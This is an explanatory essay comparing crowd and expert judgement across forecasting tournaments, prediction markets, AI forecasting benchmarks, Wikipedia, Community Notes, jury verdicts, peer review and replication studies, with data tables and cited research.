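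The public did poorly in the tournament but as well as social scientists in Grossmann's contest. Part of the reason may be that Grossmann and colleagues combined the public's forecasts, while the tournament's figure describes individual members of the public. Grossmann's contest also asked about trends for which everyone could see the recent data, which leaves less room for skill.

#### Where the two groups went wrong

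The two groups nearly tied overall, but their results differed widely by subject. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
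| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| An AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event, the experts' average Brier score on these four is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both groups did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Specialist knowledge still helped, as Arb's reviewers had guessed it might in machine learning.

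On green technology, by contrast, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million.

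In each of these cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, so their forecasts were closer when a technology advanced quickly and further off when it stalled. The tournament therefore gives little reason to prefer either group in general. It suggests that people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it, and that generalists with good records tend to expect things to go on as before. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would have been a sensible hedge for anyone who could not tell in advance whether a technology would advance quickly or stall.

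#### Arguments that changed few minds

The two groups' forecasts of the long-run risks did not converge, although the organisers had hoped they would. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, by Scott Alexander, notes that the two groups agreed quite well on risks with a clear historical record, such as natural pandemics and global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics and AI takeovers. When the organisers asked some participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their earlier forecasts.

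Alexander quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, a participant, on why discussion achieved so little. McCluskey was more worried about AI than most of his colleagues. He thought he knew as much about the subject as the experts he met, and he did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions, so people seldom got to the assumptions behind their disagreement. Many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype, like earlier advances that had led to little, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to change their minds. Later test results showed that he was right about the pace of progress, but not whether he was right about the danger.

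This fits the experiments in which argument worked best when people could check an answer once someone had explained it. Nobody could show that the risk of extinction was 3% rather than 0.4%. Waiting will not help much either, because humanity would probably survive until 2100 under both estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and views on long-run risks were all close to zero. On this evidence, a government could not decide whose long-run warnings to heed simply by choosing the best short-term forecasters. The next large batch of questions falls due in 2030 and may show whether people who forecast well three years ahead also do so eight years ahead.

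### Betting on elections

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Unlike a simple average of opinions, the price gives more weight to people who stake more money, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can profit by trading until it moves. Experts therefore emerge through trading, without anyone having to appoint them. This avoids Popper's objection to rule by the wise, but people without money or interest have no influence.

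Before the 2024 US presidential election, prediction markets gave Donald Trump a chance 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading poll-based models did. Critics attributed this to the traders being mostly young men. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested this explanation using records of individual trades supplied by Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. They found that 86% of the traders were male and half were under 30. But most of the money came from areas that voted heavily for Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, and people who made only one trade put 73% of their money on her. Traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their positions were unrelated to the politics of their neighbourhoods.

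This supports the marginal-trader hypothesis, the idea that a small number of active, unsentimental traders set the price while everyone else bets on the outcome they prefer. Limits on stakes weaken this effect. On the exchange PredictIt in 2016, where no trader could put more than $850 on a contract, people's bets followed their party more closely.

Crane and Strumpf also found that the markets' prices beat the poll-based forecasts in the national race, the seven closest states and nineteen Senate races. The national result rests on one event, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. In the table, the second column gives the constant probability of a Trump victory that would produce each Brier score, and the last column gives the score the same forecast would have earned if Harris had won.

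| Forecaster | Brier score | Equivalent chance for Trump | Score if Harris had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four markets without low betting limits | 0.166 to 0.185 | 57% to 59% | 0.32 to 0.35 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | 53% | 0.28 |
| Silver Bulletin (poll-based) | 0.241 | 51% | 0.26 |
| FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist* (poll-based) | 0.252 | 50% | 0.25 |

The markets did better because they gave Trump, who won, a slightly higher chance. He also won all seven of the closest states, but polling errors tend to go in the same direction across states, so those results are weaker evidence than seven independent contests would be. In the House of Representatives, where 24 contracts attracted less than $250,000 in total, FiveThirtyEight's model did better than Kalshi (0.192 against 0.241).

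Other researchers were less impressed with how prediction markets did in the same election. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* quotes an analysis by Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of more than 2,500 markets in the last five weeks of the campaign. Prices predicted the outcome better than chance in 93% of PredictIt's markets, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the largest exchange. The exchanges listed different contracts, so these percentages are not a reliable ranking. The price differences between exchanges for identical contracts are more telling, because such gaps would close if traders were quickly correcting every mistake.

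*The knowability of the future* examines about a million prediction-market contracts from four platforms, on twelve kinds of subject. It finds that events priced at 70 cents happened about 70% of the time, and likewise at other prices. This match, called calibration, is valuable but doesn't prove much foresight, because someone who always states the long-run frequency is also perfectly calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that prices in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low.

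Politics seems to be one of these areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, finds that political prices stay too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply. Short-term weather prices are too far from 50%. A reader can therefore improve on a price by adjusting it for the subject and time horizon.

According to research that Crane and Strumpf cite, prices on the prediction market Kalshi forecast US inflation and unemployment at least as accurately as Bloomberg's survey of professional economists, though the traders can read the survey before they bet. Crane and Strumpf also cite a study in which economists with Republican ties predicted higher growth when a Republican was president, which made their forecasts less accurate.

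#### The 2026 elections

The record since then is mixed. Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report on big surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. The markets did better in the midterms, though how much better depends on what they are compared with. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, found that they named the winners of several key races more often than late polls did. But a poll only measures what voters say at the time, and turning it into a forecast takes further work. The *New York Times* compared the markets with forecasters who do that work and concluded, as quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), that the markets were no better for most of the campaign and pulled ahead only near election day, when the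 polls and forecasts were out of date.

*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) compares Good Judgment's superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 races the day before the vote. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101, or 0.108 and 0.130 if the Republican wins the undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters' lead in Iowa, South Carolina, Ohio and Michigan is about as large as their overall lead. In all four they gave the Democrat a somewhat better chance than the market did, and the Democrat won. That could be skill, or a small lean toward Democrats that happened to match this election's results.

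Central bank decisions offer more separate tests. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that the company's superforecasters also beat Polymarket across 25 such decisions. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has an interest in both results, just as Kalshi has an interest in research favorable to markets. Still, a small group of forecasters with proven records appears able to at least match a market in which strangers trade billions of dollars.

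### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently joined these contests, and the dispute over their results is largely about what makes a comparison with humans fair. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that regularly gives AI systems new questions about the future. Half of the questions come from statistical series, such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was one of the first systems to rank above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms.

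In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts in the comparison came from 39 superforecasters who answered a single set of questions in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with the superforecasters. Good Judgment also noted that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, which suggests that it was mostly copying them.

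*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the copying of market prices in ForecastBench. For questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows every participant the platform's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Of 527 entries with enough results to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. After allowing for the large number of tests, none did reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 0.083 on their 57 settled questions, compared with 0.100 for a slightly later market price.

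On half of ForecastBench, everyone starts from a crowd's forecast and tries to improve it. Most entries made it worse, and even the most skilled humans improved it only a little. These results are stronger evidence for the crowd than for either side of the dispute. They are little guide to how any of them would do on a question that no market has priced.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, though it does not appear to have published any results by early December. More up-to-date human scores come from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which regularly compares ten of its professional forecasters with AI systems on the same live questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led the ten best systems by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer.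 The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The best AI systems are now about level with top human forecasters on short-term questions, and this is not merely because ForecastBench's human scores are old. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual system.

The Metaculus contest also tested whether larger crowds are better. The combined forecast of the ten best systems finished almost level with the professionals, while that of all 274 systems finished 12 points behind. The weaker systems lowered the group's accuracy, just as near-random voters do in the jury calculations.

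In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. The superforecasters' forecast was the closest, although they had been the most sceptical about AI in 2022. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of them questioned how much such a win would mean, because the test contains so many questions about sports, weather and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement.

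In almost every contest so far, forecasters have predicted what will happen. Officials more often need to know what will happen with and without a policy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such conditional forecasts first among the challenges that remain for AI. They are just as difficult for people, because only one of the two futures happens and nobody can score a forecast about the other.

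## Wikipedia, Community Notes and juries against professionals

Researchers chose the questions in the forecasting contests and recruited the people who answered them. Outside those contests, no researcher organises the volunteers who write an encyclopedia, the social network users who correct misleading posts, or the jurors who decide whether defendants are guilty. Paid editors, fact-checkers and judges do the same jobs, so we can compare the amateurs with professionals.

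### How a claim gets into Wikipedia

Anyone can edit almost any Wikipedia article, and the change usually appears at once. Other volunteers see it in a list of recent edits and can keep, alter or undo it. Editors who disagree should argue on the article's discussion page, and anyone who undoes other people's work more than three times in a day on the same page risks a ban. If the argument stalls, either side can invite outsiders to comment. An experienced volunteer then sums up the discussion and should weigh the arguments instead of counting votes. An elected committee can punish bad behaviour, but it does not rule on what articles should say.

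Wikipedia's sourcing rules restrict what counts as an argument, so it is not a fully open competition of ideas. Any statement that someone might challenge needs a published source that editors consider reliable, such as an academic journal or an established newspaper. Editors may not add their own research, and they should give competing views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. As a result, volunteers mostly argue about what experts have said rather than whether the experts are right.

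Wikipedia's article on the 1886 Haymarket bombing, which killed several Chicago policemen, said that the prosecutors had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bomb. The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse had studied the trial records and knew that the prosecutors had presented weeks of testimony. In a 2012 essay he described how editors kept undoing his correction because most published histories said otherwise. The rule that articles must follow the majority of published sources also keeps out many cranks. But it means that Wikipedia can quickly adopt a correction once experts have accepted it, and will usually repeat an error that they have not noticed.

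### How accurate Wikipedia is

In December 2005 the journal *Nature* published the best-known comparison of Wikipedia with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Its reporter Jim Giles and his colleagues sent specialists pairs of articles on the same scientific subject without saying which encyclopedia each came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

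Britannica demanded that *Nature* retract its comparison with Wikipedia. It said that some of the texts came from its yearbook or children's edition, that *Nature* had combined passages from separate entries, and that reviewers had seen only extracts and then complained about what was missing. *Nature* had not checked the reviewers' criticisms, some of which Britannica thought were wrong. The report also presented the two encyclopedias as close in accuracy, although Wikipedia had about a third more errors.

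*Nature* refused to retract its comparison, partly because the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia each text came from, so their mistakes should have affected both sides alike. That is a good answer to the complaint about unchecked criticisms, but not to the complaint about extracts, because shortening an entry harms only the encyclopedia it came from. Even so, the dispute is about whether Britannica's lead was modest or somewhat larger, and few people in 2005 would have expected unpaid strangers to come that close. Wikipedia's editors had worked through *Nature*'s list of errors by the end of January 2006.

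Later comparisons mostly found that Wikipedia leaves things out more often than it gets them wrong. In 2008 Kevin Clauson and colleagues looked for answers to 80 questions about medicines in Wikipedia and in a professionally edited drug database. They found answers to 40% of the questions in Wikipedia and 82.5% in the database, but four of the database's answers were wrong and none of Wikipedia's were. A 2014 study of 100 drugs found that 99.7% of the facts Wikipedia gave agreed with pharmacology textbooks, and that it included 84% of the facts the researchers looked for. But the same year, junior doctors checked ten Wikipedia articles on common and costly illnesses and reported that nine contained claims that conflicted with the medical literature.

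Political subjects are harder to grade. The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared nearly 4,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Britannica articles on American politics by counting phrases that Democratic or Republican members of Congress tend to use. Wikipedia's articles leaned further left, but the difference was smaller in articles that volunteers had revised many times. That fits the idea that contested editing reduces bias, though it takes a lot of editing and most articles get little.

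Several researchers have planted errors in Wikipedia to see how long they last. In 2004 Alex Halavais inserted thirteen, and editors removed them all within hours, but he had used a single account, so an editor who spotted one could easily find the rest. The philosopher P. D. Magnus later spread a few dozen false claims about dead philosophers more carefully, and editors removed between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. In 2005 a biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler linked him to the Kennedy assassinations for about four months. An article about an invented colonial war in India survived for about five years, and for most of that time it had a badge that marks good articles. Vandalism on a popular page disappears within minutes because thousands of readers can see that it is wrong, but a plausible falsehood on a page that hardly anyone visits may never be seen by anyone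 who knows better.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes is the system that the social network X, formerly Twitter, uses to correct misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough. Twitter began the pilot in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, and required 84% of a note's ratings to be favourable. A group of users could meet that threshold by voting together.

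Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement. It predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint fᵤ by the note's viewpoint fₙ, so it is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The program finds the values that best reproduce all the past ratings, without raters stating their politics, and the resulting viewpoints largely match the division between left and right. X decides whether to show a note mainly from iₙ, which is the approval that generous raters and shared views don't explain.

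The table compares two notes that 80% of raters found helpful. It assumes an average rating of 0.3, equally generous raters, and two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the first camp | 8 of 10 helpful | 16 of 16 helpful |
| Ratings from the second camp | 8 of 10 helpful | 0 of 4 helpful |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note's helpfulness, iₙ | 0.5 | 0.2 |

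Note B gets ratings of 1 from one camp (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) and 0 from the other (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5), so the program attributes most of the enthusiasm to the shared viewpoint. The note fails both tests described in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), which require a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5.

Note A would have to wait too, because X's program also pulls each score towards zero, as if every note started with about nine neutral ratings. After 20 ratings, note A's score is only 0.5 × 20/29 ≈ 0.34, and it would need 36 equally good ratings in total to reach 0.40. An extra favourable rating can lower a score if it comes from someone whose approval the program had already predicted.

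Community Notes guards against some shared errors by requiring agreement between people whose political errors tend to go in opposite directions. It cannot catch a mistake that both camps make. It also withholds a true note if one camp rejects it, so it is weakest against falsehoods that one camp badly wants to believe.

### Whether lay crowds can check facts

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues tested lay judgement on 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The 1,128 lay participants, recruited online, each rated twenty articles. Half saw only the headline and opening sentence, and the other half also saw the publisher's name.

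All three fact-checkers put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time, and the correlation between their accuracy ratings averaged 0.62. When eight laypeople, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, saw the publisher's name, their average rating had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than the correlation between fact-checkers. With 22 laypeople it was 0.66, which was significantly higher.

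The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because averaging three fact-checkers' ratings smooths out some of their individual quirks and makes the average easier to match. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the others as well as they agreed with one another would have correlated with that average at about 0.72. So 22 people who glanced at a headline did slightly worse than one professional who researched the article, but did it far more cheaply. Because the professionals' ratings were the answer key, the crowd could not have outscored them. Crowds also had the most trouble classifying articles on which the fact-checkers disagreed.

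In a 2024 *JAMA* article, medical researchers judged 97% of the Community Notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable subject because volunteers can link to health agencies and large trials. The figure also doesn't account for false posts that never received a note.

### Few notes, and late ones

By January 2025, volunteers had written about 1.5 million Community Notes on X. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, counted 135,000 rated helpful, 51,000 rated unhelpful and 1.3 million without a verdict. Laprevotte reports that X still shows only 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

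That is quicker than professional fact-checkers, who took a median of four days to respond to false stories in the 2022 US midterms, but slow for social media. Studies have found that a note cuts later reposts by 46% to 62%, but a post has typically had about 80% of its engagement by the time a note appears. If a note halves the remaining 20%, it prevents only about a tenth of the post's total spread.

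Notes can go unpublished for lack of ratings as well as because of political disagreement. Laprevotte looked at 530,000 notes that passed every test except the one for helpfulness score, and about a third of them had good enough ratings but too few. Among older notes in that position, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for several notes that X has already published. On past data, this rule would have added about 36,000 notes, which raters graded about as highly as the notes that only X's rule published. But notes published under both rules would have appeared a median of less than an hour earlier, so most of the delay must come from writing the notes and finding people to rate them. Looser rules may also make cheating easier, and simulations suggest that an organised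 5% to 20% of raters can already suppress notes they dislike.

Like Wikipedia, Community Notes largely relies on amateurs to choose among the findings of professionals. Borenstein and colleagues found that 5% of English-language notes link to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes that raters found helpful and 1% among those they found unhelpful. Notes about conspiracy theories and other broad false narratives were especially likely to have such a link. The researchers conclude that good notes depend on professional fact-checking, which seems too strong, since more than nine in ten helpful notes don't link to any. Volunteers can show that a photograph of a fire is from another city without a fact-checker's help, but they need somebody to have reported the fire. An earlier study found that 55% of the links in notes went to news sites and 18% to research.

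### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers submit notes written by AI, which human volunteers then rate like any others. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these systems, which they run at SpaceXAI, the company behind X. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed. It picks posts that are likely to earn a note, researches and drafts several versions, and discards those that other models predict raters will dislike. If early ratings are poor, it deletes the note. X now shows 86% more notes a day than it did before AI writers joined.

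Among posts with a published note, 42% had received notes only from AI, so many of these posts would probably have had no note otherwise. But the system learns from what raters approved in the past, and raters can approve notes that are wrong. When one program writes half the published notes, a weakness in its research can affect thousands of notes at once, while human writers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

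An independent test supports the claim that AI-written notes are good by the raters' standards. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI notes more helpful on average, with the smallest gap on the right. But X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. This seems to be mainly because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher. Their advantage was clear on health and conspiracy theories and negligible on posts about AI-generated images and videos.

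### Meta replaces its fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, announced that it would replace its partnerships with fact-checkers in the United States with community notes. By September 2026 the program had more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 notes. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026), Mündges calculates that this is 0.036 notes per contributor and points out that neither total measures whether the notes do any good.

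Meta's notes seem to miss most of what the professionals used to catch. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Instagram notes covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. A single site's list is a narrow test, and volunteers may have corrected other posts that the site ignored. Mantzarlis also found that notes on the November 2026 midterms challenged politicians but were not always fact-checks.

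Meta began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries in September 2026. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the company suggested its work with traditional fact-checkers could end. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, says it thinks notes could improve discussion if they are fast, numerous and hard to manipulate, but warns of the dangers in repressive countries, in some elections and during conflicts. Where the government can punish dissent, opposing camps may agree only because people are afraid.

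### Juries and judges

Juries are the oldest of these systems and the most tightly controlled. Courts summon citizens at random, and lawyers can have some of them dismissed. Each side presents evidence and cross-examines the other's witnesses, while a judge keeps out material such as most hearsay. Jurors may not do their own research. They deliberate in private and, in serious American criminal cases, must agree unanimously on a verdict, for which they give no reasons. An acquittal is final. A convicted defendant can appeal, but appeal courts mostly look for legal mistakes rather than reconsider the facts. The process is therefore designed to get the verdict right the first time and has little capacity to correct it later.

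In the 1950s the legal scholars Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal jury trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the exercise with about 300 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Both studies counted each hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

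| | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

The similarity is striking, given how much juries and the law had changed in half a century. The rate of agreement between judge and jury varied between courts, from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix. In most disagreements, the jury was more lenient than the judge, which Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, also describe as the overwhelming pattern in this research. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complex evidence or complex law led to more disagreement. Juries seem to need stronger evidence than judges do before they convict.

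### Estimating how often verdicts are wrong

Agreement between judges and juries does not measure accuracy. If their errors are independent, a judge and a jury will agree in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²) whether each is right 90% of the time or only 10%. Some agreement also comes from chance. Excluding hung juries, Kalven and Zeisel's judges would have convicted 83.5% of defendants, and the juries convicted 67.9%. Two people who convicted at those rates without looking at the evidence would agree 62% of the time, compared with the 80% observed.

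Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, used the agreement rate to estimate how often juries are right. If judge and jury are equally accurate, with accuracy p and independent errors, they agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives

p = ½(1 + √(2a − 1)).

The 77% agreement in the newer trials, excluding undecided juries, gives p = 87%, and the 80% in the older ones gives 89%. Spencer argues that these figures are probably too high. Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so a good liar can mislead both, and their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. The estimate for juries is also lower if judges are more accurate than juries. A ten-point gap, for example, lowers it from 87% to 82% in the newer trials.

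Spencer used a statistical model to estimate the two kinds of error separately. The model treats each defendant's guilt as unknown and estimates it from the verdicts and from how strong the judge and the jurors thought the evidence was. The best-fitting version implies roughly the following errors in 1,000 trials where 280 defendants are innocent and 720 are guilty.

| | Judge | Jury |
|---|---|---|
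| Convicts an innocent defendant | 105 | 70 |
| Acquits a guilty defendant | 15 | 100 |
| All errors | 120 | 170 |

By these estimates the judge makes fewer mistakes, but the jury convicts fewer innocent people. The jury is better if convicting an innocent person is more than about two and a half times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and in Anglo-American law it has traditionally been considered much worse than that. How to weigh the two errors is a question of value, so a judge's expertise does not settle it.

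The estimates come from 290 trials in four courts that the researchers did not choose to be representative. The difference between juries and judges in convicting the innocent is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in acquitting the guilty is much clearer. The study also compares up to twelve jurors with a single judge. Condorcet's theorem would give the twelve a large advantage if their errors were independent, but jurors hear the same evidence and then talk until they agree. Nobody has compared juries with equally large panels of judges on thousands of real trials, which would be a fairer test.

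Comparing judges with juries also cannot reveal the mistakes they share. Those usually come to light only through new evidence from outside the courtroom, as happened when DNA tests began to clear American prisoners in 1989. In 2014 Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated from exonerations that at least 4% of defendants sentenced to death in the United States between 1973 and 2004 were innocent. Lawyers and campaigners investigate death sentences far more thoroughly than burglary convictions, so most wrong verdicts in ordinary cases probably go undiscovered.

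## How science checks its own findings

Scientists, unlike courts, can reopen a question at any time. Before a journal publishes a paper, an editor usually asks two or more specialists whether to accept it. This is peer review, a form of expert judgement, and the reviewers are unpaid and mostly anonymous. After publication, anyone may criticise the paper, repeat the experiment or redo the calculations, which is much closer to open debate. Researchers have tested both stages by planting errors in manuscripts and repeating published work.

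### What reviewers catch

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues wrote a manuscript about a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, put ten major and thirteen minor errors into it, and sent it to the reviewers of a journal of emergency medicine. Of the roughly 200 who replied, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers who advised rejecting the paper found 39% of the major errors, and the fifteen who advised accepting it found 17%.

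The same year, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted, and altered it to contain eight weaknesses. The 221 reviewers who sent back reports mentioned two of them on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a course, a self-study package or no training, and sent them three papers with nine major errors each. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.7 and 3.0 in the next two. Training had only a small effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, likewise concluded from ten studies that training may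 slightly improve error detection.

Journals use several reviewers to catch more errors, but the gain is limited because some errors are much easier to see than others. If each of three reviewers independently had a 29% chance of spotting each error, together they would catch 64%. Suppose instead that 80% of reviewers notice each of three of the nine errors and only 4% notice each of the other six. One reviewer still finds 29% on average, but three together find only about 41%, because they mostly report the same three errors. In Schroter's trial, reviewers most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

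These tests probably understate how many errors reviewers can find, since a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may see no point in listing the rest. But that does not explain why some reviewers recommended accepting Baxt's paper.

### Two committees for the same papers

Reviewers also have to judge whether a paper is good enough to publish. There is no correct answer to check these judgements against, but a conference can test whether its reviewers agree. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, did this in 2014 and 2021. Conference papers in that field count for as much as journal articles do elsewhere.

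In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, secretly gave a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees reached opposite decisions on 23% of 882 papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had accepted the same share of papers at random. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The proportion was also about half in 2014, when the conference was less than a fifth of its 2021 size.

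The committees agreed least on which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, followed up on its papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that were published elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting excellent ones. This is a reason to trust peer review more to filter out bad work than to rank good work.

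More reviewers would reduce the noise. In 2021 the two NeurIPS committees' average scores for a paper had a correlation of 0.59. By the usual formula for averages, doubling the number of reviews per paper would raise this to about 0.74, but NeurIPS would need roughly 8,000 more reviewers. Some disagreement would remain, because people want different things from research. Co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed with one another about a third of the time.

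### Repeating published studies

A replication uses new data to address the same question as an earlier study. Since 2012, several large teams have replicated findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences, usually with bigger samples than the originals. They have mostly counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By the usual convention, an effect is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

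*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) summarises the first four projects in the table. The last is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports its results.

| Project | Findings tested | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, from three journals (2015) | 97 | 36% |
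| Experimental economics, from two journals (2016) | 18 | 61% |
| Well-known psychology findings, "Many Labs 2" (2018) | 28 | 50% |
| Social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | 62% |
| Social and behavioural sciences, from 54 journals (SCORE, 2026) | 164 papers | 49% |

Specialists had approved nearly all of this work before publication. Even real effects were usually smaller than the original studies had reported. In SCORE, the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the typical effect explained 1% of the variation between people, down from about 6%.

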